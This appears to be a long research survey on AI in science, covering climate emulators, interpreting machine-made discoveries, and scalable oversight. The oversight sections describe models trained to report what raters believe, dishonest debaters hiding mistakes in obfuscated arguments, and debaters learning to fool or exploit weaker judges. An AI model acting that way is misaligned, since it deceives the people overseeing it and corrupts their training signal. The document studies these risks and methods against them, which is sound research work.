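The models in the table had similar errors for average past conditions, so those errors could not have shown which models would cool the land. Accuracy on the last decade's warming was a better guide, since the three models that underestimated that warming were the same three that failed later. But the two ArchesWeather models passed that check and still missed the extra warming over land.

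Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, explain one reason why past data are not enough. Carbon dioxide and sea temperature have risen together, so a network cannot tell which of them caused a change in the air. Suppose that the warming of the land is

L = aS + bC

where S is the warming of the sea in degrees and C is the rise in carbon dioxide, measured so that in the past it rose by one unit for each degree of S. Past data then determine only the sum a + b. A model with a = 1.4 and b = 0.1 gives 1.5 °C of land warming for each degree at sea, and so does one with a = 0.3 and b = 1.2. If somebody warms the sea by 4 °C and leaves carbon dioxide alone, the first model warms the land by 5.6 °C and the second by 1.2 °C.

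An earlier version of ACE2 produced only about 0.3 °C of warming between 1980 and 2020, which was too little, when researchers gave it the observed sea temperatures but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. Other versions had left carbon dioxide out, as Henn and colleagues required, because they worried that a network could infer the date from its steady rise and memorize when particular events occurred.

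Clark and colleagues solved the problem with simulations of conditions that could not occur in nature. They ran SHiELD nine times for five years each, warming the sea steadily while setting carbon dioxide to a new random level every 30 days. An emulator trained partly on these runs matched SHiELD's response to a sea 4 °C warmer with a typical error of 0.22 °C. It needed 90 simulated years of training data, compared with 120 or more for its predecessors.

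An emulator that misjudges how much of an effect comes from carbon dioxide and how much from ocean warmth may still do well on scenarios where both keep rising together. The error would matter more if people lowered carbon dioxide while the ocean was still warm.

### Straight lines and noisy data

Some emulators predict a map of the future climate directly from emissions, without simulating the weather. The oldest such method, linear pattern scaling, uses only straight lines. One line relates total carbon dioxide emissions to global temperature, and each place has its own line relating global temperature to a local variable such as rainfall.

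*The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) tested this straight-line method on a standard benchmark where deep learning had held the best scores. The method beat ClimaX, a network with 100 million weights, on three of four quantities, including temperature and rainfall. The rainfall result was surprising because rainfall does not respond linearly to warming.

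The researchers traced part of the networks' trouble to chance. The benchmark averages only three runs of a conventional climate model for each emissions scenario, so natural fluctuations lasting decades remain in the data, and a flexible network can fit them as if they were effects of emissions. Averaging 50 runs instead of three makes these fluctuations about four times smaller. With 50 runs, a network could beat the straight lines on rainfall, though not on temperature.

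The ground truth in this benchmark is the output of a conventional model, and the test scenario has emissions between those of the training scenarios. A good score shows that an emulator can fill gaps between already simulated scenarios. That is enough for many planners, because simulating a single scenario can take weeks on a supercomputer and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Pattern scaling's assumption is also visible, so experts know where to distrust it, for example when temperatures rise past a target and then fall.

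### What supports a conventional climate model?

Conventional climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes, often about 100 kilometers wide, and calculate how air, heat and water move between them. Clouds are much smaller than the boxes, so modelers represent them using approximate rules with adjustable numbers, such as how quickly droplets turn into rain. They tune some of these numbers until the simulated climate resembles the observed one. For these models too, then, a match with the recent past is weaker evidence than it looks. Even the people who build the models only partly understand how they behave.

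Physical laws provide better support, because they will still hold in 2080. Energy will still be conserved, and air will still hold about 6 to 7 percent more water vapor for each degree of warming. But these laws do not determine the cloud rules. Zhang and Merlis note that conventional models differ substantially in how much sunlight they predict clouds will reflect in a warmer world.

Agreement among models built by different groups adds some support, but less than it would if the models were independent, because modeling centers share ideas, code and observations. Models that use the same poor rule for clouds can all make the same error. Agreement is most persuasive when people can also explain it, as they can for land warming more than the ocean.

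Modelers can also simulate climates of the distant past. About 20,000 years ago, ice sheets covered much of North America and the air contained far less carbon dioxide. Ice cores, pollen and sediments from the sea floor preserve evidence of temperatures at the time. Modelers mostly tune their models to recent observations, so simulating this period is closer to a real test than matching the twentieth century. However, the evidence is patchy, and a model that gets an ice age right may still get clouds wrong in a hotter world.

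### How much of this can AI models borrow?

Developers can build physical laws into an AI model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) argues that conservation laws help models generalize to new conditions. But a model can obey a law about global totals and still get much else wrong. ACE2 conserves air and moisture exactly, yet versions of it have still cooled the land. When researchers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide in a version called ACE2-SOM, the simulated air became moist far too quickly. The built-in constraint balanced the water budget by cutting rainfall about ten times as much as in SHiELD.

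NeuralGCM relies more on physics, because its core calculates how air moves at every step. In Zhang and Merlis's test, it was the only one of three AI models to reproduce the strong warming high above the tropics and the faster westerly winds that go with it. DLESyM, which has no such core, also warmed the land plausibly in Henn and colleagues' test. But its developers fill in the land with nearby sea temperatures, and they had warmed those values too, which may have helped. The version of NeuralGCM with rainfall drifted and became unstable on Nvidia chips, so Zhang and Merlis had to run it on Google's.

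A network can also learn a physical relationship if today's weather shows it. In all three AI models in that test, global rainfall increased by about 3 percent per degree of warming, roughly as much as in a conventional model. Zhang and Merlis suggest that this was possible because ERA5 shows how humidity depends on temperature and how rainfall depends on humidity. This is the strongest argument for trusting a learned model in a warmer world, but it has to be made separately for each quantity, since ACE2 got land temperatures wrong even though it got global rainfall right.

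If AI models were all trained on ERA5, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among conventional models. Zhang and colleagues found that their AI models tended to make errors on the same records. An emulator trained on SHiELD adds no independent support when it agrees with SHiELD.

Past climates could provide a fairer test. No six-hourly record of the ice age exists to train a network on, but researchers could give an AI model the ice sheets and sea temperatures of that time and compare its results with pollen records. Henn and colleagues' comparison did not include such a test. A model trained only on ERA5 would probably do poorly, because its training data includes ice sheets only in their present places.

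An AI model can most safely be trusted on these grounds when it is used only to predict what a conventional model would calculate. Nobody can check for decades whether land will warm by 5 °C, but anyone with a large enough computer can run SHiELD to check whether it calculates 5 °C. Any evidence that supports SHiELD then also supports the emulator, which shares SHiELD's errors. People still need to check the emulator in many places. Clark and colleagues ran their new emulator for 1,000 years in each of four climates. Three runs were stable, but in year 506 of the other, water nearly vanished from the simulated stratosphere and the world warmed by 1.6 °C in about eight years, for reasons they do not yet know.

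## Can people come to understand a finding after the machine has made it?

People sometimes come to understand a machine's finding months or years after it appears. They can study the finding itself, look inside the model that produced it, or rework it into a simpler form, often with the help of AI.

In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) borrow a test of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it and can see the theory's typical consequences without an exact calculation. For example, someone who understands gases can tell, without working out the pressure, that a sealed can will burst in a fire. On this definition, other people can check whether someone understands a phenomenon by asking them what would happen in a new case.

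### Working out why a design works

Krenn, a physicist, writes software that designs experiments. He and Champion argue that if a design outperforms every human one, it must contain ideas people can learn from, but they say extracting those ideas usually takes weeks. "Must" seems too strong, since a design could also perform better because of many small adjustments that don't add up to an idea.

His hardest cases are designs for gravitational-wave detectors. The LIGO detectors in the United States send laser light back and forth along two four-kilometer arms and measure changes in length smaller than the width of a proton. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a search for better layouts using a program called Urania. Urania starts from a grid of mirrors and beam splitters and adjusts up to 463 numbers, such as how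 much light each mirror lets through. A mirror that lets nearly all the light through has almost no effect, so the program can change the layout by adjusting these numbers. A physics simulator scores the results. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, Urania had found some 50 designs that were more sensitive in simulation than an optimized version of Voyager, a proposed successor to today's LIGO.

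People wrote the search procedure and the simulator, they know the laws of optics, and no opaque neural network was involved, but the designs still baffled them. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari said the early designs "looked like alien things".

To find out what mattered, the researchers had the program make each mirror fully transparent or fully reflective and keep the change if the sensitivity hardly fell. They then simplified three designs by hand. They concluded that in one of these, meant for detecting supernovae, light amplifies the signal by pushing on mirrors that weigh only 10 grams. To test this, they made the mirrors infinitely heavy in the simulation so that light could not move them, and the signal became about a thousand times weaker.

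The other two explanations are less complete. One design, for observing what happens after neutron stars merge, lost half its sensitivity when the researchers simplified it, so their explanation doesn't cover what produced the other half. The third design is an all-purpose detector. According to Quanta Magazine, the team took months to see that a three-kilometer ring of circulating light was probably reducing quantum noise by a method Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* instead describes an all-purpose design that recycles the signal in an unusual way, which widens the range of frequencies it can detect. The two accounts may describe different parts of the same design, or different designs.

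| Krenn's designs | How well people understand them |
|---|---|
| A new way to produce entangled photons (2017) | Explained |
| Entangled photons with a signal that confirms success (2021) | Explained almost at once, and extended to more complex cases |
| Entangling particles that have never met | Explained by an idea from another area of optics, then built in China |
| Three simplified gravitational-wave detectors | Main mechanisms identified |
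| The other detectors, nearly 50 | Mostly unexplained, though many share a layout with the three |

Krenn and his co-authors wrote optimistically in 2023 that they could "conceptualize" the unorthodox designs. In 2026, Krenn and Champion wrote of the same project that after half a year "we failed to understand why they worked". Both statements can be true if the physicists know what several parts do but lack a general principle for what a good detector looks like. That would be only partial understanding by de Regt's test. Hanks also reported in 2025 that many of the tricks in the collection remained baffling.

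The 2021 design was much easier to understand because Krenn's group had changed how the software represents experiments. A program called Theseus draws each one as a network of points and lines and removes every line it can. In the group's 2024 paper, *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, a language model writes a short program that generates the designs for a whole family of experiments. Someone who reads the program can see what stays the same as the experiments get larger, which is hard to see from a single design.

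However, a short answer can still be unclear. The physicist Kyle Cranmer and his colleagues used machine learning to find a formula for how densely dark matter clumps together. The formula fits the data better than the one people had devised, but Cranmer told Quanta Magazine that "it's lacking the story about how you get there".

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

For decades, chess players have learned by studying computers' moves. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to take ideas directly from inside a program, AlphaZero. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

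When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares possible continuations, and each position in a continuation produces a long list of numbers inside its network. The researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one, and looked for a direction v in this space of numbers, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every move t

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers along the better and worse continuations. If the preferred line consistently scores higher in that direction, the direction may represent something AlphaZero is aiming for. Schut and colleagues call it a concept.

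Most such directions are useless or already familiar to people. To filter them, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate a concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. A comparison with human games removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

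| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 percent. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to come out ahead by giving up the queen a few moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

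Four grandmasters are a small sample, and they may have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than the specific concepts. The researchers could have tested this by showing some players random positions from AlphaZero's games. They ran that comparison only on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from positions chosen to illustrate a concept.

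The players also learned these ideas without being able to name them. Schut and colleagues describe some of them, for example as maneuvers that span the whole board, but warn that these descriptions oversimplify. A grandmaster who finds the right move in a new position meets de Regt's test at least in part, but cannot teach the idea to others in writing.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

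AlphaZero's concepts were worth extracting because AlphaZero wins. But a model can predict extremely well without containing anything like what people hope to find in it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation it accounted for) above 0.9999.

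In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could also predict planets' positions, because he had found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², and his law applies to much more than planets. To find out whether the network had learned this law, the researchers trained it further on examples of the forces and then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The search method was not at fault, because it recovered Newton's law when the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities.

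This experiment tests how the network adapts to a new task, not which calculation it performs when it predicts an orbit. Still, a physicist who tried to extract a law of gravity from the network would have gotten a nonsensical one.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) say they think the network failed because of its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this badly, and without accurate distances it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates, added noise to the training data to stop errors from accumulating, and varied how many past positions the network received. The network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when it received a long history, and represented forces,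 as Newton did, when it received only the most recent positions.

This explains the failure well but is less encouraging for discovery. Liu and colleagues knew which restriction to try because they knew that Newton's laws need only a planet's recent positions. A biologist studying an unknown process would not know whether to limit the network's input in this way, and could mistake a description like Kepler's for the underlying law.

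Newer AI agents show a similar gap between prediction and explanation. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) asked agents to run experiments in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws and scored their predictions and explanations. GPT-5.5 soon made very good predictions by fitting flexible equations, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave more accurate explanations of the strangest worlds.

### Claims from inside biological models

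Biologists have begun to extract claims from trained models and test them. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on such fragments, and the model can use them to detect Alzheimer's disease. In January 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, reported that Pleiades relied heavily on the fragments' lengths. Goodfire then trained a much simpler model on fragment lengths alone. Given one person with Alzheimer's and one without, the simpler model gave the person with the disease a higher score 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* adds that the simpler model also worked on a separate group of people.

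This is biologically plausible because fragment patterns reflect how cells package their DNA and how they die, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. But how a clinic stores blood can also affect the DNA in it. If the patients' samples were stored longer than the others, the fragment lengths could reflect storage time instead of disease. The second group is useful evidence against this if a different clinic handled its samples. Goodfire sells this kind of analysis, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

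Researchers have had mixed results trying to understand what AI models of single cells have learned. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) describes an automated search that screened dozens of ideas about what one such model, scGPT, contains. One idea met criteria set in advance, and the researchers turned it into a compact, separate algorithm for analyzing how blood cells develop. They report that it performs competitively with existing methods.

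Others had hoped to learn which genes control which from how strongly a model connects them. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) found that these connections mainly show which genes are active together. Two genes can be active together because a third controls both, so an accurate map of the model's connections could still mislead a biologist about the effect of switching one of the two genes off.

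*From Observation to Insight* (2026) considers this a basic limitation, because interpretability research explains "the *model*, not the *world*". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) accordingly recommends treating a mechanism found inside a model as a hypothesis to test in an independent experiment. The mathematicians who proved a theorem about knots had already worked this way, and Goodfire has begun to do so.

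### Reworking a machine's proof

Mathematicians have an easier task, because their rewrite of a machine's proof only has to be a valid proof and doesn't have to describe what the machine did.

In early November 2026, a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The result means that, for yes-or-no questions, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer on most random inputs, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has been certified in the proof checker Lean and that experts have gone through it and understood it.

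Later that month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables joining a group of towns. Their algorithm finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network, which researchers had been trying to achieve for decades. Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely the model GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

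Khanna and his colleagues therefore worked out an explanation before they published. Nobody has yet done this for the Riemann proof, which dates from the same month.

Krenn and Champion would like AI systems to take over more of this work. They point out that people learn from one another by talking, not by examining each other's neurons. They propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain a discovery with diagrams and examples, answer questions and set exercises. The exercises are the most valuable part of the proposal, because a student who can solve new ones has learned something even if the teacher's account of its own reasoning is unreliable.

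### What an explanation can get wrong

An explanation of a machine's finding can be convincing and still misdescribe how the model reached it. Suppose a network that classifies moles is responding to the rulers in the photographs. A language model asked to explain the network's classifications might cite the moles' ragged edges. A dermatologist would accept this explanation because ragged edges are a real warning sign. But a clinic that relied on it would not expect the network to fail on photographs without rulers.

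An accurate explanation of a model can also be wrong about the world. The formula with two cosines accurately summarizes the orbit network's predictions about force, but it does not describe how gravity works.

Which mistake matters more depends on the person's goal. Someone who wants to use the model on new cases needs to know what it actually responds to. Someone who wants to learn about skin or gravity can take an idea from the model, then ignore the model and test the idea. Neither of them can judge whether an explanation is correct by how satisfying it feels.

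This is close to the worry in Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. An illusion of understanding is a mistake people make about their own grasp of a subject. Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, describe three:

- In an illusion of explanatory depth, people think they understand something more deeply than they do.
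- In an illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit their AI tools.
- In an illusion of objectivity, scientists think that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, although it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists who treat AI as a trusted colleague become prone to illusions of understanding, and that whole fields may then narrow to the same few methods and questions. They fear a science in which "we produce more but understand less".

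Their article draws on psychology experiments about trust but does not measure how often scientists working with AI have these illusions. The detector designs show how an illusion of exploratory breadth could arise. Urania searched an enormous number of layouts, so someone could wrongly believe that it had searched all possible detectors. It searched only layouts that fit on its grid, and its scores left out some sources of noise, such as small errors in alignment.

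Illusions of depth are easier to detect, because people can test their understanding on a new case. Schut and colleagues tested the grandmasters on new puzzles after showing them AlphaZero's ideas, which the players called "clever" and "very nice". Readers could not have known from this praise alone that one player would solve five more puzzles than before and another only one more.

### Do useful results have to wait?

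On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories, including Terence Tao, accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that the real goal is understanding, that solving problems is only a proxy for it, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. A neuroscience paper, *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), takes a similar view of models of the brain, arguing that "even perfect prediction is no substitute for mechanistic explanation". Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, predicted the planets' movements well even though it wrongly had them moving in circles upon circles around the Earth.

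Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, describe the opposing view, on which scientists accept accurate predictions without trying to see inside the model. They instead hope for machines that write theories people can read. They argue that such a machine could itself stay opaque, just as scientists don't have to submit brain scans with their papers.

Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, take a middle position, treating understanding as a practical skill that comes in degrees. Twenty years ago, some astronomers dismissed simulations as not "real" theory. Most now accept them as tools with known limits, and they may come to accept opaque models in the same way.

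The case for using a finding before anyone understands it is strong when a direct test is available, as it was for metformin. It also holds to some extent in mathematics. Many published theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the Lean proof makes all of them unconditional, although nobody understands the proof.

But understanding also helps people catch mistakes that don't show up in a score. When Krenn's group scored detectors at too few frequencies, Urania produced designs that were sensitive only in very narrow bands at those frequencies. Someone who saw only the scores would have thought the designs were excellent. The simplified designs also had too much noise from heat in the mirrors. The physicists knew that longer cavities allow a wider beam, which reduces this noise, so they set a minimum cavity length of five meters and ran the optimization again.

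The medallists are therefore right that something is lost when people stop at the answer, but this is a reason to keep studying a result, not to leave it unused in the meantime. Finding the time to study each result is a harder problem. If each of the 50 detector designs that Urania found in weeks took half a year to understand, one team would need 25 years to understand them all.

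## Can weaker judges tell whether a stronger AI is right about science?

People who cannot study every AI finding themselves must judge many findings partly by what AI systems tell them. This is fairly safe if a proof checker or a laboratory can test the claim, but for many scientific claims the test would take years or does not exist. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided.

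Researchers developed most of these methods for training AI. Developers commonly train a language model by having people compare its answers, fitting another program to their preferences, and adjusting the model until its answers score well with that program. This can reward only answers that look right to people. Suppose a model reads X-ray patterns and reports whether each sample contains a new compound, and the chemists who rate its reports would judge 90 of every 100 samples correctly on their own. They will approve 90 of every 100 reports from a model that always reports the truth, but all 100 from a model that reports whatever they would believe, so training favors the second model.

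Both models give the same reports on the 90 samples that the chemists judge correctly, so the chemists can't use those samples to tell the two models apart. The reports differ only on the ten samples that the chemists get wrong, where an honest report would be most useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds that approving a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one. Approval teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejection only withholds a reward.

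In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) say they know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. The evidence for these methods comes from theory and small experiments.

### Sandwiching

Testing an oversight method requires someone who knows the right answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design for this, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of its non-expert supervisors and that of experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers from the model. Experts take part only at the end, when they score the results.

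For example, suppose chemistry students have to decide whether each of 100 powders is a new compound, with help from a model that knows more crystallography than they do. The students are right about 55 powders on their own, the model is right about 70 when asked directly, and the students are right about 82 when they question the model by some new method. The method has added something, because the students did better with it than either they or the model did alone. If they had scored 70, they might just have been repeating the model's answers.

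The design simulates cases where no expert knows the answer, but success with students and ordinary compounds may not carry over to experts judging findings beyond anyone's knowledge.

### A debate about a powder

The best-studied method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018. They hoped that a judge who could not solve a problem could still tell which debater was right, because each debater would have a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

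Suppose a robotic laboratory has made a gray powder. One AI system claims the powder is a new compound whose atoms follow an ordered pattern. Its opponent claims the powder is a known compound in which the same elements mix at random. The judge is an administrator who can't analyze X-ray data.

The proposer first gives its reasons: the powder contains the right elements, its X-ray pattern fits the predicted structure, and nobody has reported that structure before. The opponent accepts the list of elements but attacks the reason it considers weakest, arguing that the known compound fits the pattern just as well. The proposer answers that their patterns should differ at one point, because only the ordered structure should produce a peak at 18 degrees, and claims that the chart shows this peak. The opponent replies that the chart shows only noise there. The judge then checks the chart at 18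 degrees.

If the line is flat, the proposer loses, because it said that the ordered structure requires a peak. The judge does not need to check the elements or search the literature, because the opponent had every reason to attack those points and didn't.

That inference is only as reliable as the opponent. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may overlook the same thing, such as the possibility that the powder is a mixture of two substances. Debate also works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe, which offers limited support for that assumption. But the questions were matters of opinion, and in science this advantage helps only if the debater's belief is true.

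### How much the judge has to read

Irving and colleagues also worked out what debate could achieve in principle. They assumed an efficient judge, whose working time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. If a single adviser supplies a proof, this judge can settle problems whose answers have short proofs that are quick to check, as the factors of 8,051 can be checked by multiplying them. With two debaters who have unlimited computing power, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than the class the judge can settle with a single adviser.

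Certain board games on very large boards show why an opponent helps the judge. To prove that the first player can force a win, a lone adviser might have to list an answer to every possible reply. Two debaters can instead play one game, each making its best moves, and the judge only has to see who wins.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge needs to read. In their basic method, one debater writes out a computation of s simple steps, each of which combines two earlier values. The other debater accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow. The judge reads which step that is, then reads its result and the two values that went into it. In total, the judge reads at most

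log₂(s) + 3

bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. For a computation with a billion steps, that is about 33 bits. More generally, for every question that debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

These theorems assume that the honest debater plays perfectly, that the judge never misreads a step, and that the data already determine the answer. The last two assumptions could both fail when a real judge reads a noisy chart.

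### When nobody can find the flaw

Real debaters also have limited computing power, which lets a dishonest one hide a mistake. Suppose the proposer defends its compound with 200 calculations that would each take a month to check. Each is meant to show that some competing mixture of substances would not form instead. The opponent knows that compounds of this kind nearly always turn out disordered, so it has good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, but it can't tell which calculation contains the mistake. If the rules require it to name one, a guess has a 1 in 200 chance of being right, so the proposer will usually win.

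An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion, but nobody can show that any particular step is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments have already appeared in experiments without anyone planning them. Letting the opponent in a debate simply say "there must be a mistake somewhere" would not help, because it could say the same about a sound argument.

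Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules. The proposer, now called the prover, still divides its claim into parts. The opponent, called the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must choose a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

In the example, the estimator might give each calculation a 97 percent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2 percent. The judge would therefore reject the conclusion although nobody has found the mistake. To prevent this, the prover would have to show that the estimator's probabilities for particular calculations were too low, and it can't do so reliably if it can't identify the sound ones.

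The price is that the method also rejects some correct arguments. It accepts only those that are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion:

| Argument | Chance that each part is true | Chance that the conclusion holds |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 calculations must be right | 99.9%, lowered to 99% | 82%, falling to 13% |
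| Any six of ten separate measurements are enough | 90%, lowered to 80% | 99.8%, falling to 97% |

If a stable argument exists, an honest prover can always win with it. An honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, using about as much computing power as the prover. These guarantees suit empirical claims supported by several kinds of evidence. A long mathematical proof is close to the worst case, since one bad line can ruin it, but mathematicians can use proof checkers to catch such errors.

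An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the paper's current authors found and corrected the mistake, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

### Debate in experiments

Early tests of debate gave conflicting results, apparently because the judges could see different things. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used questions about a text that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and helped more when the researchers optimized the debaters for persuasiveness. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. Some of debate's success when the text was hidden probably came from debaters quoting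 useful passages that the judge could not otherwise read.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who has access to all the information. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. In three of five pairings of models, debate made the judges clearly more accurate, mainly because they approved fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference.

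In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges mostly stopped checking once they had a critic's opinion to summarize. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so a single critique seems to provide most of the benefit with fewer steps.

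Before relying on an AI critic, a laboratory could apply this finding by measuring whether the critic outperforms the human judges on old cases with known answers, and whether the judges open the chart. However, a computer could check the answers in these experiments, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the result extends beyond such answers.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on questions closer to science in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules), and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. Judges chose a statement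 before and after reading the debate. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

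Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The people's starting score cannot be compared with the models' because the researchers deliberately included many people with false beliefs.

A separate group of people heard from one adviser instead of two debaters, and their accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people and a single adviser does not. But the percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The people who read debates also ended only a little above the 50 percent they would have scored by guessing.

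AI judges are cheap and fast, so it would be convenient if they could replace human judges in debates. But the results in the table give little reason to expect this to work with weak models. Ding and colleagues cite an older finding by the developers of ChemCrow, an AI agent for chemistry, that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

Debate is also starting to show results as a way of training models, according to Carro and colleagues. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported that models trained through debate exploited flaws in their grading less often than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. Wells and colleagues improved accuracy in mathematics using a weaker AI judge, but their debaters also learned tricks for fooling the judge. Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight in 2025 and found that all four worked less well as the gap in capability between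 the supervised system and its weaker supervisor grew.

### Training a strong model on a weak one's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a weak supervisor labels many examples, mistakes included, and a stronger model trains on the labels. Researchers hope that the strong model will learn the task the supervisor was attempting and not copy the mistakes. They measure success by the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model at its best that the training recovers:

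(achieved − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the supervisor's accuracy, "achieved" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the supervisor's labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose students identify 60 percent of powders correctly, a strong model trained on their labels gets 75 percent, and the same model trained on correct labels gets 90 percent. The training recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half of the gap. If the model had copied the students exactly, it would have recovered none of the gap.

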